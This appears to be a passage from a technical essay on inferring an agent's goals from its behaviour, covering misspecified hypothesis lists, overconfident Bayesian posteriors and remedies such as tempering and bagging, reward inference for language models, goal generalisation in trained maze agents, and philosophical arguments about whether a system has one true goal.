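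The range widens quickly if the lengths are less certain. If each of the four lengths could be off by two bits either way, the probability of the top right could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.93. A forecast that wide is hardly more informative than the prior-free bounds of Bellot and colleagues, which rule out neither place.

### Room for a goal that nobody listed

All these figures assume that the agent has one of the four goals. An observer who doubts this can reserve some probability for "none of these". If the observer reserves 0.10, the forecast for the changed maze is 0.40 for the top right, 0.50 for the bottom left and 0.10 for whatever an unlisted goal would lead to.

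The reserve reduces the loss when the agent goes somewhere unexpected, but slightly increases it otherwise. Suppose the plain mixture gives a probability of 0.02 to the rest of the maze, to allow for errors. If the agent goes there, the reserve cuts the loss from 3.9 nats to 2.3. If the agent goes to one of the two expected places, the reserve adds about 0.09 nats to the loss. The reserve therefore lowers the average loss if the agent goes elsewhere in more than about one such maze in 20.

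More evidence from familiar mazes never shrinks the reserve if it stands for goals that also lead to the corner in all 100 mazes, such as "reach the square farthest from the start". A reserve for random movement would vanish after a few mazes, because random movement predicts the record badly. The observer has to judge how large the reserve should be, and might base this on how often earlier lists of goals for similar systems turned out to be incomplete.

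*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that a posterior over the listed goals can't show whether any of them is right, because it only compares them with each other. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of possible preferences doesn't include distance from the table, so the robot takes the push as evidence for a preference that is on the list.

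Bobu and colleagues address this problem by inferring the rationality parameter $\beta$ along with the goal. If the right goal is on the list, the person's actions look nearly optimal under it, and $\beta$ is high. If the actions look erratic under every goal on the list, $\beta$ is low for all of them, and the robot can detect that the list is missing something. They tested this on a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

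The warning appears only when behaviour fits none of the listed goals. In the 100 mazes the agent looks highly reliable under all four goals, so $\beta$ would be high for each of them even if the real goal were a fifth. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when a person's input happens to fit a listed goal fairly well, the robot treats the remaining mismatch as noise, and that this happens more easily with a richer list. Only more varied input can reveal that the real goal is missing from the list.

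### When averaging does worse

Averaging over all the possibilities that the evidence leaves open can also make predictions much less accurate. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers that average the predictions of many settings of a neural network's weights with classifiers that use only the most probable setting. More probable settings counted for more in the average. On ordinary test images, the average was more than five percentage points more accurate than the single setting. On heavily pixelated versions, the average got 44% right and the single setting 69%.

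They trace the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as zero. The weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it affects no prediction and its posterior is the same as its prior. The average therefore includes many arbitrary values for it. If noise lights up the corner at test time, those values disrupt the prediction. The single most probable setting has this weight at zero, where the prior peaks, so noise in that pixel doesn't affect its predictions.

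Like a pixel that was always black, the cheese never changed position during the observations. In both cases the forecast for a new situation comes directly from the prior, so a poor prior gives a poor forecast. The single setting did better because ignoring a pixel that used to be black happens to be a good response to noise. Committing to T means ignoring the cheese, which is right for only some agents.

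An ensemble of ten separately trained networks beat the Bayesian average on most of the corruptions, so the experiments don't show that averaging itself is a mistake. Izmailov and colleagues also improved the Bayesian average by changing the prior to keep weights small in directions along which the training images don't vary. For goals, the equivalent would be a prior based on what trained agents tend to learn.

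### Chance differences between wrong goals

The four maze goals tie exactly, but goals that only roughly describe a system usually don't. Each observation fits one of them slightly better, and these differences add up under Bayes' rule.

Suppose that two goals are both wrong and fit equally well on average, and that the difference between their log probabilities varies from one observation to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. If the observations are independent, the total after $n$ of them has a standard deviation of

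$$0.1\sqrt{n}\ \text{nats}$$

After 100 observations, the log odds favouring one goal over the other are 1 nat, or odds of about 3 to 1. After 10,000, they are 10 nats, or about 22,000 to 1. The observer is then almost certain of one goal, even though both are wrong and a second record of the same length could easily favour the other.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, demonstrate the effect with a fair coin. An observer starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. After $n$ tosses with $x$ heads, the odds of the first to the second are

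$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{2x-n}$$

The posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of half the tosses. This becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows.

| Tosses | Probability that neither hypothesis exceeds 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 |

If one hypothesis is less wrong than the other, its posterior eventually approaches 1, but the observer may be confident of the worse one for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 40% hypothesis with one of 42%, which is closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of cases. They conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable".

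Biologists had long been suspicious of posteriors close to 100% for evolutionary trees. In one simulation, the true tree was among the candidates, but the model of how DNA changes was slightly wrong. With sequences of 10,000 sites, the analysis rejected the true tree at the 1% level in a quarter of the cases. The planner plays the same role in goal inference as the model of DNA does here, so an observer may have the right goal on the list and still reject it because the planner is slightly wrong.

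A maze agent can behave like the coin. Suppose that the cheese is now always at the bottom left, that only T and C are on the list, and that the agent goes to the corner or the cheese at random, with a 50% chance of each. Each trip multiplies the odds by 49 in favour of one goal or the other. After 100 mazes, there is a 92% chance that the observer is more than 99.9% sure of one goal. The observer then gives one place a probability of about 98% for the next maze, when it should be 50%.

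The error in this example comes from fixing the agent's reliability at 98%. If the observer instead averages over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, the agent looks very unreliable under either goal. Both goals then explain the record equally well, and the forecast stays near 50%. Bobu and colleagues treat low reliability under every goal as a warning sign.

Yang and Zhu note, however, that if the two hypotheses are identical, the posterior stays at one half, just as the odds of T to C never moved in the original 100 mazes. If the odds have hardly moved, an observer should suspect that the goals haven't yet made different predictions. Extreme odds are harder to interpret because they can come from either a real difference between the goals or an accumulation of chance differences.

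### Giving the record less weight

One fix is to add the missing hypothesis. An observer who gives the fair coin some prior probability no longer becomes certain of a biased one, but Yang and Zhu warn that for evolutionary trees the posterior then depends heavily on that prior probability. The alternative is to give the evidence less weight.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, ask how probable it is that a hypothesis would produce data close to the record, instead of exactly the record. They show that this is roughly the same as raising the probability of the record to a power below 1, which statisticians call tempering:

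$$P(B \mid g)^{\zeta} \quad\text{with}\quad \zeta = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

The observer chooses $\alpha$, and $n$ observations count as $n\zeta$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$ and 10,000 observations, the gap of 10 nats shrinks to 0.1, and odds of 22,000 to 1 become 1.1 to 1. In one example, the observer wants to tolerate errors of about two percentage points in the frequency of heads, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1{,}250$. The observer then still treats a coin that lands heads 51% of the time as fair, but not one that lands heads 56% of the time.

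Because the effective number of observations has a ceiling, the uncertainty never disappears. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate for a model that is only approximately right, but they say the main disadvantage is that the posterior can be wider than necessary. A fixed exponent would impose no ceiling. With an exponent of one half, the typical gap still reaches 10 nats, but after 40,000 observations instead of 10,000.

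*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a matching result that the forecasts still converge on those of the single best-fitting hypothesis as the record grows, provided the exponent stays within fixed bounds. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) propose learning the exponent from the data instead of choosing it in advance.

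Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, average the posteriors from about 100 resampled records. The observer makes each new record by picking observations at random from the original, allowing repeats, and then calculates its posterior. A hypothesis that leads only because of a few lucky observations loses its lead in many of the new records, so the averaged posterior is less extreme.

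With two equally wrong hypotheses and a long record, the ordinary posterior provably gives nearly all the probability to one of them, and each is favoured half the time. The bagged posterior, which averages the posteriors from resampled records, gives each hypothesis a probability close to one half if the resampled records are much shorter than the original but not too short. If they are as long as the original, the probability it gives a hypothesis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Bagging also helps when one hypothesis is better. In a case where the better hypothesis's expected lead is twice the lead's standard deviation, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse hypothesis in about 1 record in 50. The bagged posterior gives the better hypothesis a probability below 10% in fewer than 7 records in 100,000. However, bagging is slightly too cautious when one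 of the hypotheses is exactly right. The theory assumes independent observations, so an observer of the maze agent should resample whole mazes, not single steps.

Neither method helps with an exact tie, because goals that match each other in the probability they give every maze in the record still match after tempering or resampling. Both methods can weaken the evidence that would break the tie. Suppose a record has 10,000 familiar mazes and one with the cheese moved, in which the agent went to the cheese. Ordinary updating cuts the probability of T from 0.444 to about 0.016. Tempering with $\alpha = 100$ cuts it only to 0.435, because it reduces the weight of the one informative maze as much as that of each uninformative one. Bagging leaves it at about 0.17, because more than a third of the resampled records omit the informative maze. An observer who tempers should therefore count only the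 mazes in which the goals disagree. Here that gives $n = 1$, and tempering hardly changes the result.

No general rule yet exists for how much to discount the evidence. The blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) observes that statisticians usually accept ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous quantities but not for choosing between separate models, even though either kind of problem can be rewritten as the other.

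### The Alignment Auditor

A language model produces far more behaviour to learn from than a maze agent does, and there are far more candidate goals to consider. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a posterior over reward functions for language models. They object that earlier methods usually return a single, possibly overconfident reward function.

Researchers tested the method on models whose training reward they knew. They trained a copy of an ordinary language model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each of many prompts, the observer sees one short continuation from the trained copy and one from the original, and has to work out from these pairs what the training rewarded.

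The candidate rewards are weighted sums of features, $R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text $o$. The probability that the trained copy's text $o^+$ beats the original's text $o^-$ is

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(R_\theta(o^+) - R_\theta(o^-))}}$$

This is the exponential planner for a choice between two options, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight in $\theta$, so it favours no feature over another. Since the exact posterior is intractable, Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

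They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, this was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five. They interpret the drop as a large reduction in ambiguity, even though accuracy on pairs was about the same (76.0% and 75.2%).

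A narrower posterior isn't necessarily more correct. Yang and Zhu's coin observer also ends up with a very narrow posterior on a false hypothesis. A weighted sum of fixed features is at best an approximation to what a language model pursues, and Bou and colleagues call it restrictive for complex behaviour. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If the one-round and five-round versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing must come from approximating the Bayesian update. If the single round used fewer pairs, the additional data would produce some narrowing under any model, right or wrong.

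Bou and colleagues also tested whether the posterior can show when it is unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored about 0.55 to 0.58 using the toxicity classifier, about 0.63 to 0.70 using the average inferred reward, and 0.86 to 0.88 using the variance of the reward across the posterior. This is good evidence for keeping a distribution over reward functions, since a single reward function has no variance to check.

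The variance also rose with an output's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is unsurprising, because the variance of a weighted-sum reward with uncertain weights necessarily grows as the features move away from their average. The variance can therefore flag unfamiliar text even if the inferred reward is wrong.

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. On the toxicity task, it was 0.043 for pairs and 0.094 for single texts with Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.046 and 0.052 with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, where the known reward was for helpfulness, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one on both measures. These figures were calculated after rescaling the probabilities using labelled examples, which an auditor of a system with an unknown goal might not have.

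The accuracy and mean squared error for pairs with Llama-3.2-1B can't both describe the same probabilities. Favouring the wrong text gives a squared error of at least 0.25, so doing so in 24.8% of pairs gives a mean of at least 0.062, but the reported mean is 0.053. Perhaps only one of the two figures reflects the rescaling.

Good calibration on familiar kinds of text also says little about new ones. In the 100 mazes, all four goals are equally well calibrated.

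In the last stage, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model, using the inferred reward in place of the classifier. With the posterior from the second round or later, toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. With the first-round posterior, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". They attribute this to the first posterior being too ambiguous.

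The experiment does not fully support that explanation, because the training used only the posterior mean, a single reward function, and gave the model no information about how wide the posterior was. The first-round failure shows that the first mean was a poor reward, and the later successes show that the later means were good ones for this purpose. Ramachandran and Amir's result justifies averaging the candidate rewards when acting on an agent's behalf, but the average does not show which outputs the candidates score differently. To test whether the full posterior helps at this stage, one could train a second model with a penalty for outputs whose reward is uncertain, and compare the two models on unfamiliar prompts.

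## Whether there is one true goal to be uncertain about

When the observer gives T (the corner) a probability of 0.444, this could mean that the agent has one goal and the observer doesn't know which. The same weights could also describe a system with several goals, which either values the corner and the cheese at the same time or pursues one on some trips and the other on the rest. Repeated trials can distinguish a single unknown goal from alternating goals. There may also be no fact about the system that makes any of these goals the right one, and then it is unclear what 0.444 is a probability of. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact about which goals a system has.

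### Running the changed maze twice

Suppose the observer puts the yellow cheese at the bottom left, lets the agent run, then resets it and runs it again. If the agent has one goal and makes no errors, both trips end in the same place, whichever goal it is. If it draws a goal afresh for each trip, using the posterior probabilities as the odds, the two trips end in the same place with probability

$$0.444^2 + 0.556^2 \approx 0.51$$

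| Event | One unknown goal | Fresh draw for each trip |
|---|---|---|
| The next trip ends at the top right | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Two trips end in the same place | 1 | 0.506 |
| Ten trips all end in the same place | 1 | 0.003 |
| At least one of ten trips ends at the top right | 0.444 | 0.997 |

An observer who needs only one forecast can ignore the difference, but it matters a lot if the system will run many times and must never reach the top right.

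The test still works if the agent makes errors. If it goes to the wrong place 2% of the time, two trips that end in different places favour a fresh draw by about 13 to 1. Two trips that end in the same place favour a single goal by only about 2 to 1, so a good case for a single goal needs several matches.

The second maze should have different walls, because a deterministic network with no memory of the first trip would otherwise repeat itself, whatever its goals. Changing the walls also changes the distances, and an agent that values the corner and the cheese equally but dislikes walking will go to whichever is nearer. The observer can predict its choices from the distances, even though they might appear to alternate. Under the definition used here, such an agent has one goal that is not on the observer's list, a utility function that gives points for both places.

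Goals that alternate may also persist. If an agent keeps its goal from one trip to the next with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws a new one, two consecutive trips match 95% of the time, so the observer should space the trips out. Real animals seem to behave somewhat like this. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fits a model with several intentions, each with its own reward function, to mice in a labyrinth. It finds an "exploring" intention and a "tired" one that takes the mouse back to the entrance. An exploring mouse is more likely to switch to "tired" than to keep exploring, and then usually stays "tired" until the trial ends. The switching prior that Orseau and colleagues used for their gridworld triangle describes the same kind of system.

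### Maze agents that prefer some objects to others

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides much better data on how trained agents choose when their training leaves the choice open. The agents are neural networks with 4.8 million parameters that take an image of an 8-by-8 maze as input. In training, the maze contains a goal object such as a red cross. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it.

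Brown and Young used twelve goal objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second object from the eight red and black ones, which produced 96 more agents. Their preference analysis uses these 108 agents. For the rest of the work, they added agents whose training mazes also held an unrewarded distractor object, for a total of 298.

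They tested every agent in mazes with two objects. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects, and each of the 276 possible pairs defined a test environment. They ran each agent 100 times per pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Training without distractors never rewards a choice between objects, so the agents could easily have behaved erratically.

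Instead, their choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

This assumption is the exponential planner applied to one choice, and it is demanding because it links the pairs. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it has to pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure is an average over almost all of the 298 agents and excludes pairs whose choice rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

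Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the pattern depended on the shape. The agent trained on red crosses went mostly for crosses, whereas the agent trained on red diamonds went mostly for red things. Colour also had more influence than shape in Langosco and colleagues' yellow line experiment. An observer who drew a general rule about colour and shape from any one of these experiments would be overconfident in predicting the next.

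Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and also valued crosses. When the two goal objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained little. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

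### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from the training history alone, without watching the agent. They call their method latent policy gradients. It replaces the network with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for every other feature. The matrix $S$ describes how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how far the change spills over to other features. The simulated agent reaches each object with probability proportional to $e^v$, and reaching neither counts as an option with value 0.

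During each stage of training, $w$ moves step by step in the direction that most increases

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal object and $h(p)$ is the entropy of the two outcomes, reaching it or not. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from learning to reach the goal object every time. Without a distractor, $w$ stops changing when the goal object's value reaches $1/\tau$. Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.4 and an 81% chance of reaching the object. A second stage starts from the first stage's final $w$.

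A simplified version shows why early goals persist. It assumes that all features have the same learning rate, nothing spills over, every value starts at zero, and each stage raises the goal object's value to 1.4.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

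In the middle row, the red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Training has to add only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. The second stage does not lower the value of diamonds, so the simulated agent ends up preferring red diamonds, worth 1.75, to the red crosses it has just trained on.

The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young choose them to make the simulated agents' choices match the real ones. They measure the mismatch as the extra log loss from using the simulated probabilities instead of the observed frequencies. It averages 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. Giving every object a separate score for each agent requires fitting 7,152 numbers directly to the agents' choices, and the average is still 0.092. The method closes nearly four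 fifths of the gap between assuming equal probabilities and the best that any model with a single score per object can do.

The method does almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with a loss of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it had a loss of 0.185 on agents with two. A version that considers only the last stage has a loss of 0.204 on the full data, so earlier training matters. The order of the stages matters much less overall, since a version that ignores order does nearly as well as the full method.

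An observer weighing near-tied goals can use this to base prior odds on how the system learned instead of on how long each goal's description is. "Seeks crosses" and "seeks red things" are about equally long, but an agent trained on red crosses is much more likely to favour crosses. So far the evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so their results don't show how much two agents with the same training would differ.

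### "Wants crosses" or "wants red things"

Neither phrase describes the red cross agent very well. Consider an agent that scores objects, adding 2 for being a cross and 1 for being red. These made-up numbers show how a graded utility function differs from a simpler goal. The table compares this agent with two others. The first wants only crosses, and picks a cross over anything else 73% of the time. The second never makes a mistake, but wants only crosses on 73% of its trips and only red things on the rest.

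| Choice | Wants crosses | Alternates | Graded utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross over red diamond | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Red cross over blue cross | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Red diamond over blue diamond | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Red cross over blue diamond | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

All three agents choose the blue cross over the red diamond equally often. An observer who has seen only that pair might split the posterior between "wants crosses" and "wants red things" and wait for more evidence to show which is right. If the agent has a graded utility function, no evidence will show this, because both goals are wrong.

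Brown and Young's results favour the graded description, since one score per object predicts so many held-out choices and agents keep valuing features from earlier training. But they didn't compare this description with a model of alternating goals. They also averaged each pair over many mazes, so an agent that sometimes picks the red diamond may be choosing at random or picking the diamond whenever the diamond is much nearer. Running the same agent repeatedly at matched distances would help distinguish these cases.

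### Two good interpretations and no deeper fact

So far, the right answer has been some utility function, even if nobody had listed it as a candidate. Dennett denies that there must always be a right answer. In *True Believers*, he contrasts two views of having a belief. On one view, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus, which is a fact about what is inside them. On the other, it is more like asking whether they have style or talent.

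Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) develops this with two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some of what Jones treats as noise and fails only about 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less work. Minimising description length can partly settle this dispute, because once the record is long enough, Brown's pattern saves more bits in recording errors than it adds in stating the pattern. Dennett's point about work remains, since description length doesn't include the effort of calculating predictions.

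Jones and Brown then interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not on every detail, so they sometimes bet differently on what she will do, even in matters of life and death. Each wins some of these bets and puts his losses down to noise. Suppose their wins and losses contain no pattern that either could use to improve. Dennett concludes that in that case both have found real patterns in her behaviour, and no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she believes.

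What happened with Yang and Zhu's coin could also happen with goals. Say two goals make the same prediction in 90 of 100 mazes, and the system does what they predict in 85 of those. In the other ten mazes, the goals make different predictions and each is right five times. Both goals are then right 90% of the time. If nothing about the ten mazes indicates which goal will be right, even odds are the best available forecast for those mazes. But if the observer applies Bayes' rule with a fixed error rate, chance will eventually make one goal look almost certain.

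The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that rival interpretations can be equally good, but considered this harmless, like giving a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. That comparison suits the utility functions $u$ and $2u$, which represent the same preferences. Dennett objects that it doesn't suit interpretations that predict different behaviour.

He does concede that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for example if its defenders have to invent ever more far-fetched excuses for its failures. He also accepts that the details of Ella's brain activity just before she acted would have favoured one of the bets. He thinks, though, that using those details means replacing interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires with a lower-level description, which predicts better but takes far more work.

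The easiest step to challenge is the assumption that there is no pattern to which interpretation predicts correctly when the two disagree. Dennett argues that this is possible but doesn't claim that it is common. For Brown and Young's agents, "wants crosses" and "wants red things" would each predict correctly in some of the cases where they disagree, but an observer who looked at which cases could combine the two into a graded utility function that predicts better than either. When two interpretations each keep being right some of the time, that is therefore a reason to look for a third, and there is a case for indeterminacy only if that search fails.

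### Many goals for the same policy

Even an observer who knows exactly what a system would do in every situation has many goals and beliefs to choose from. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), such an observer describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, and interprets it by pairing it with an imagined environment that sometimes gives an invisible success signal. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would have a higher probability of at least one success in that environment. The environment stands for the system's beliefs and the success signal for its goal, so the observer has to choose both together.

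One of their examples shows how different two permissible interpretations can be. An agent has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on its first step and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. From then on, action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the agent can't tell which environment it is in. It should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and a second success adds nothing.

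An observer can explain this choice by saying that the agent thinks it is probably in X but no longer cares about success there. An equally consistent explanation is that the agent is certain it is in Y and still wants to succeed. The two explanations differ on both the agent's beliefs and its goal, but they imply exactly the same behaviour from that point on. Further observation can't distinguish them unless the observer also knows what happened on the first step and how the agent forms its beliefs.

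McGregor and colleagues also prove that for every deterministic policy, there is an environment and goal for which that policy is the only optimal one. Their proof uses a version of the copying goal in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, gives the formal proof and shows the converse, that only a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. If a policy that chooses at random is optimal, the deterministic policies it mixes do equally well. A system that draws a fresh goal for every trip therefore never follows the only optimal policy for any goal, unless the comparison is restricted to a class of policies such as those without memory.

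McGregor and colleagues present their result as a kind of no-go theorem that challenges Orseau and colleagues' attempt to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they don't treat all permissible goals as equal. A contrived goal gets little weight under a length penalty, and none if it isn't on the list of candidate goals. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that their framework lacks a crucial part, a way to rank permissible interpretations. So the theorem shows that consistency with behaviour isn't enough to single out a goal, but it doesn't show that all consistent goals are equally good. Whether there is one true goal then depends on whether the ranking reflects something about the system, and a ranking by description length partly reflects the observer's choice of language.

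### How finely to describe a goal

The problem of granularity would remain even if everybody agreed on a ranking. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese in general, that particular piece, or cheese now but not tomorrow. If a list of conditions describes the goal, adding a condition gives a new goal that may also fit everything the mouse has done. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide between these goals without a precise definition of the goal, and such definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

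An observer can distinguish any two versions of a goal by experiment if they would lead to different behaviour in a situation the observer can create, such as offering the mouse a different piece of cheese. However, no finite set of experiments covers every possible condition, so the observer will never arrive at a most detailed goal. This matters for forecasting only if the untested conditions will make a difference where the system will run. For example, a developer doesn't need to know whether a delivery robot would still want to deliver parcels on the Moon.

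They conclude more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a measurement describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness partly supports this, since its score changes with the variables that a goal may refer to. But a quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the variables, the planner and the list of goals will calculate the same score, and their model's forecasts can turn out right or wrong.

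### What internals and future behaviour could settle

One reply to these arguments is that such large predictive success needs an explanation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing a system as an intentional agent is useful, perhaps even indispensable, for explaining what it does, this is good evidence that it is one. This reasoning supports the claim that the maze agent has some goal, but it doesn't help us choose between the corner and the cheese as long as attributing either goal is equally useful.

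Future behaviour can often settle that choice. A trained network's weights, together with the maze and any random numbers it uses, determine where it goes, so there is already a fact about where it would go if somebody moved the cheese, even if nobody ever does. If it would reliably go to the cheese, T is a bad description of it. The uncertainty between T and C is therefore about something real, at least where their predictions differ. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation, there may be no right answer about which one to name.

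Whether looking inside a system could settle such cases depends on what a goal is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys philosophical theories of belief and desire. Interpretationism and some forms of dispositionalism (the view that mental states are tendencies to behave) attribute beliefs and desires mostly on the basis of what a system does or would do. On these views, if two goals fit all of a system's possible behaviour equally well, there is nothing further to discover. Representationalism holds that beliefs and desires depend on a system's internal representations. A representationalist could say that an agent wants the cheese because it represents the cheese as its target, even if another goal would produce the same behaviour.

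Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals this way. Different networks may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. They imagine, for example, a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance.

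That result is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. One could run each network on examples from both tasks and see which it gets right, so there is a fact about what it learned even though the classifiers couldn't read it from the weights. Activations have been more informative than raw weights. Probes of the language model's activations recovered a rough map of its grid, though it was unclear whether the model used that map to choose its moves. Intervening on a network would give more convincing evidence. If changing only a maze network's internal representation of the cheese's location sent the agent to the new location, C would explain this and T would not.

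A system's beliefs may stay vague even with good access to its internals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a person who gets to the office and realises they have forgotten their keycard. Many sentences could describe what they believed on the way there, and according to the paper, there is probably no deeper truth about which of them the person believed.

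### What the posterior means in each case

If the system has one of the listed goals, the probability that this goal is T is 0.444. The right experiment will move this probability close to 0 or 1. Ten trips through the changed maze all give evidence about the same unknown goal, so the observer should expect the tenth trip to end where the first nine did.

If the system draws a new goal for each trip, 0.444 is an estimate of how often it draws T, and that estimate should approach 0 or 1 only if the system always draws the same kind of goal. If 30 of 100 trips ended at the top right, the estimate should be near 0.3. Ordinary updating over a list of fixed goals would wrongly make the observer nearly certain of one goal, so the observer needs a posterior over how often the system draws each goal.

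If a system values several things at once, the weights in its utility function measure how much it values each one, not the probability that each is its goal. An agent that values the cheese twice as much as the corner wants both, rather than having a two-thirds chance of wanting the cheese. An observer may be unsure of the weights and can express that uncertainty as a posterior over different weightings.

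If no fact settles which goal the system has, a goal's posterior weight can't be the probability that it is the true goal. Forecasters can still use the weights to decide how much to rely on each goal, much as Jones and Brown could pool their bets on Ella. The bound on the mixture's log loss still holds, because its proof doesn't assume that any of the goals is true.
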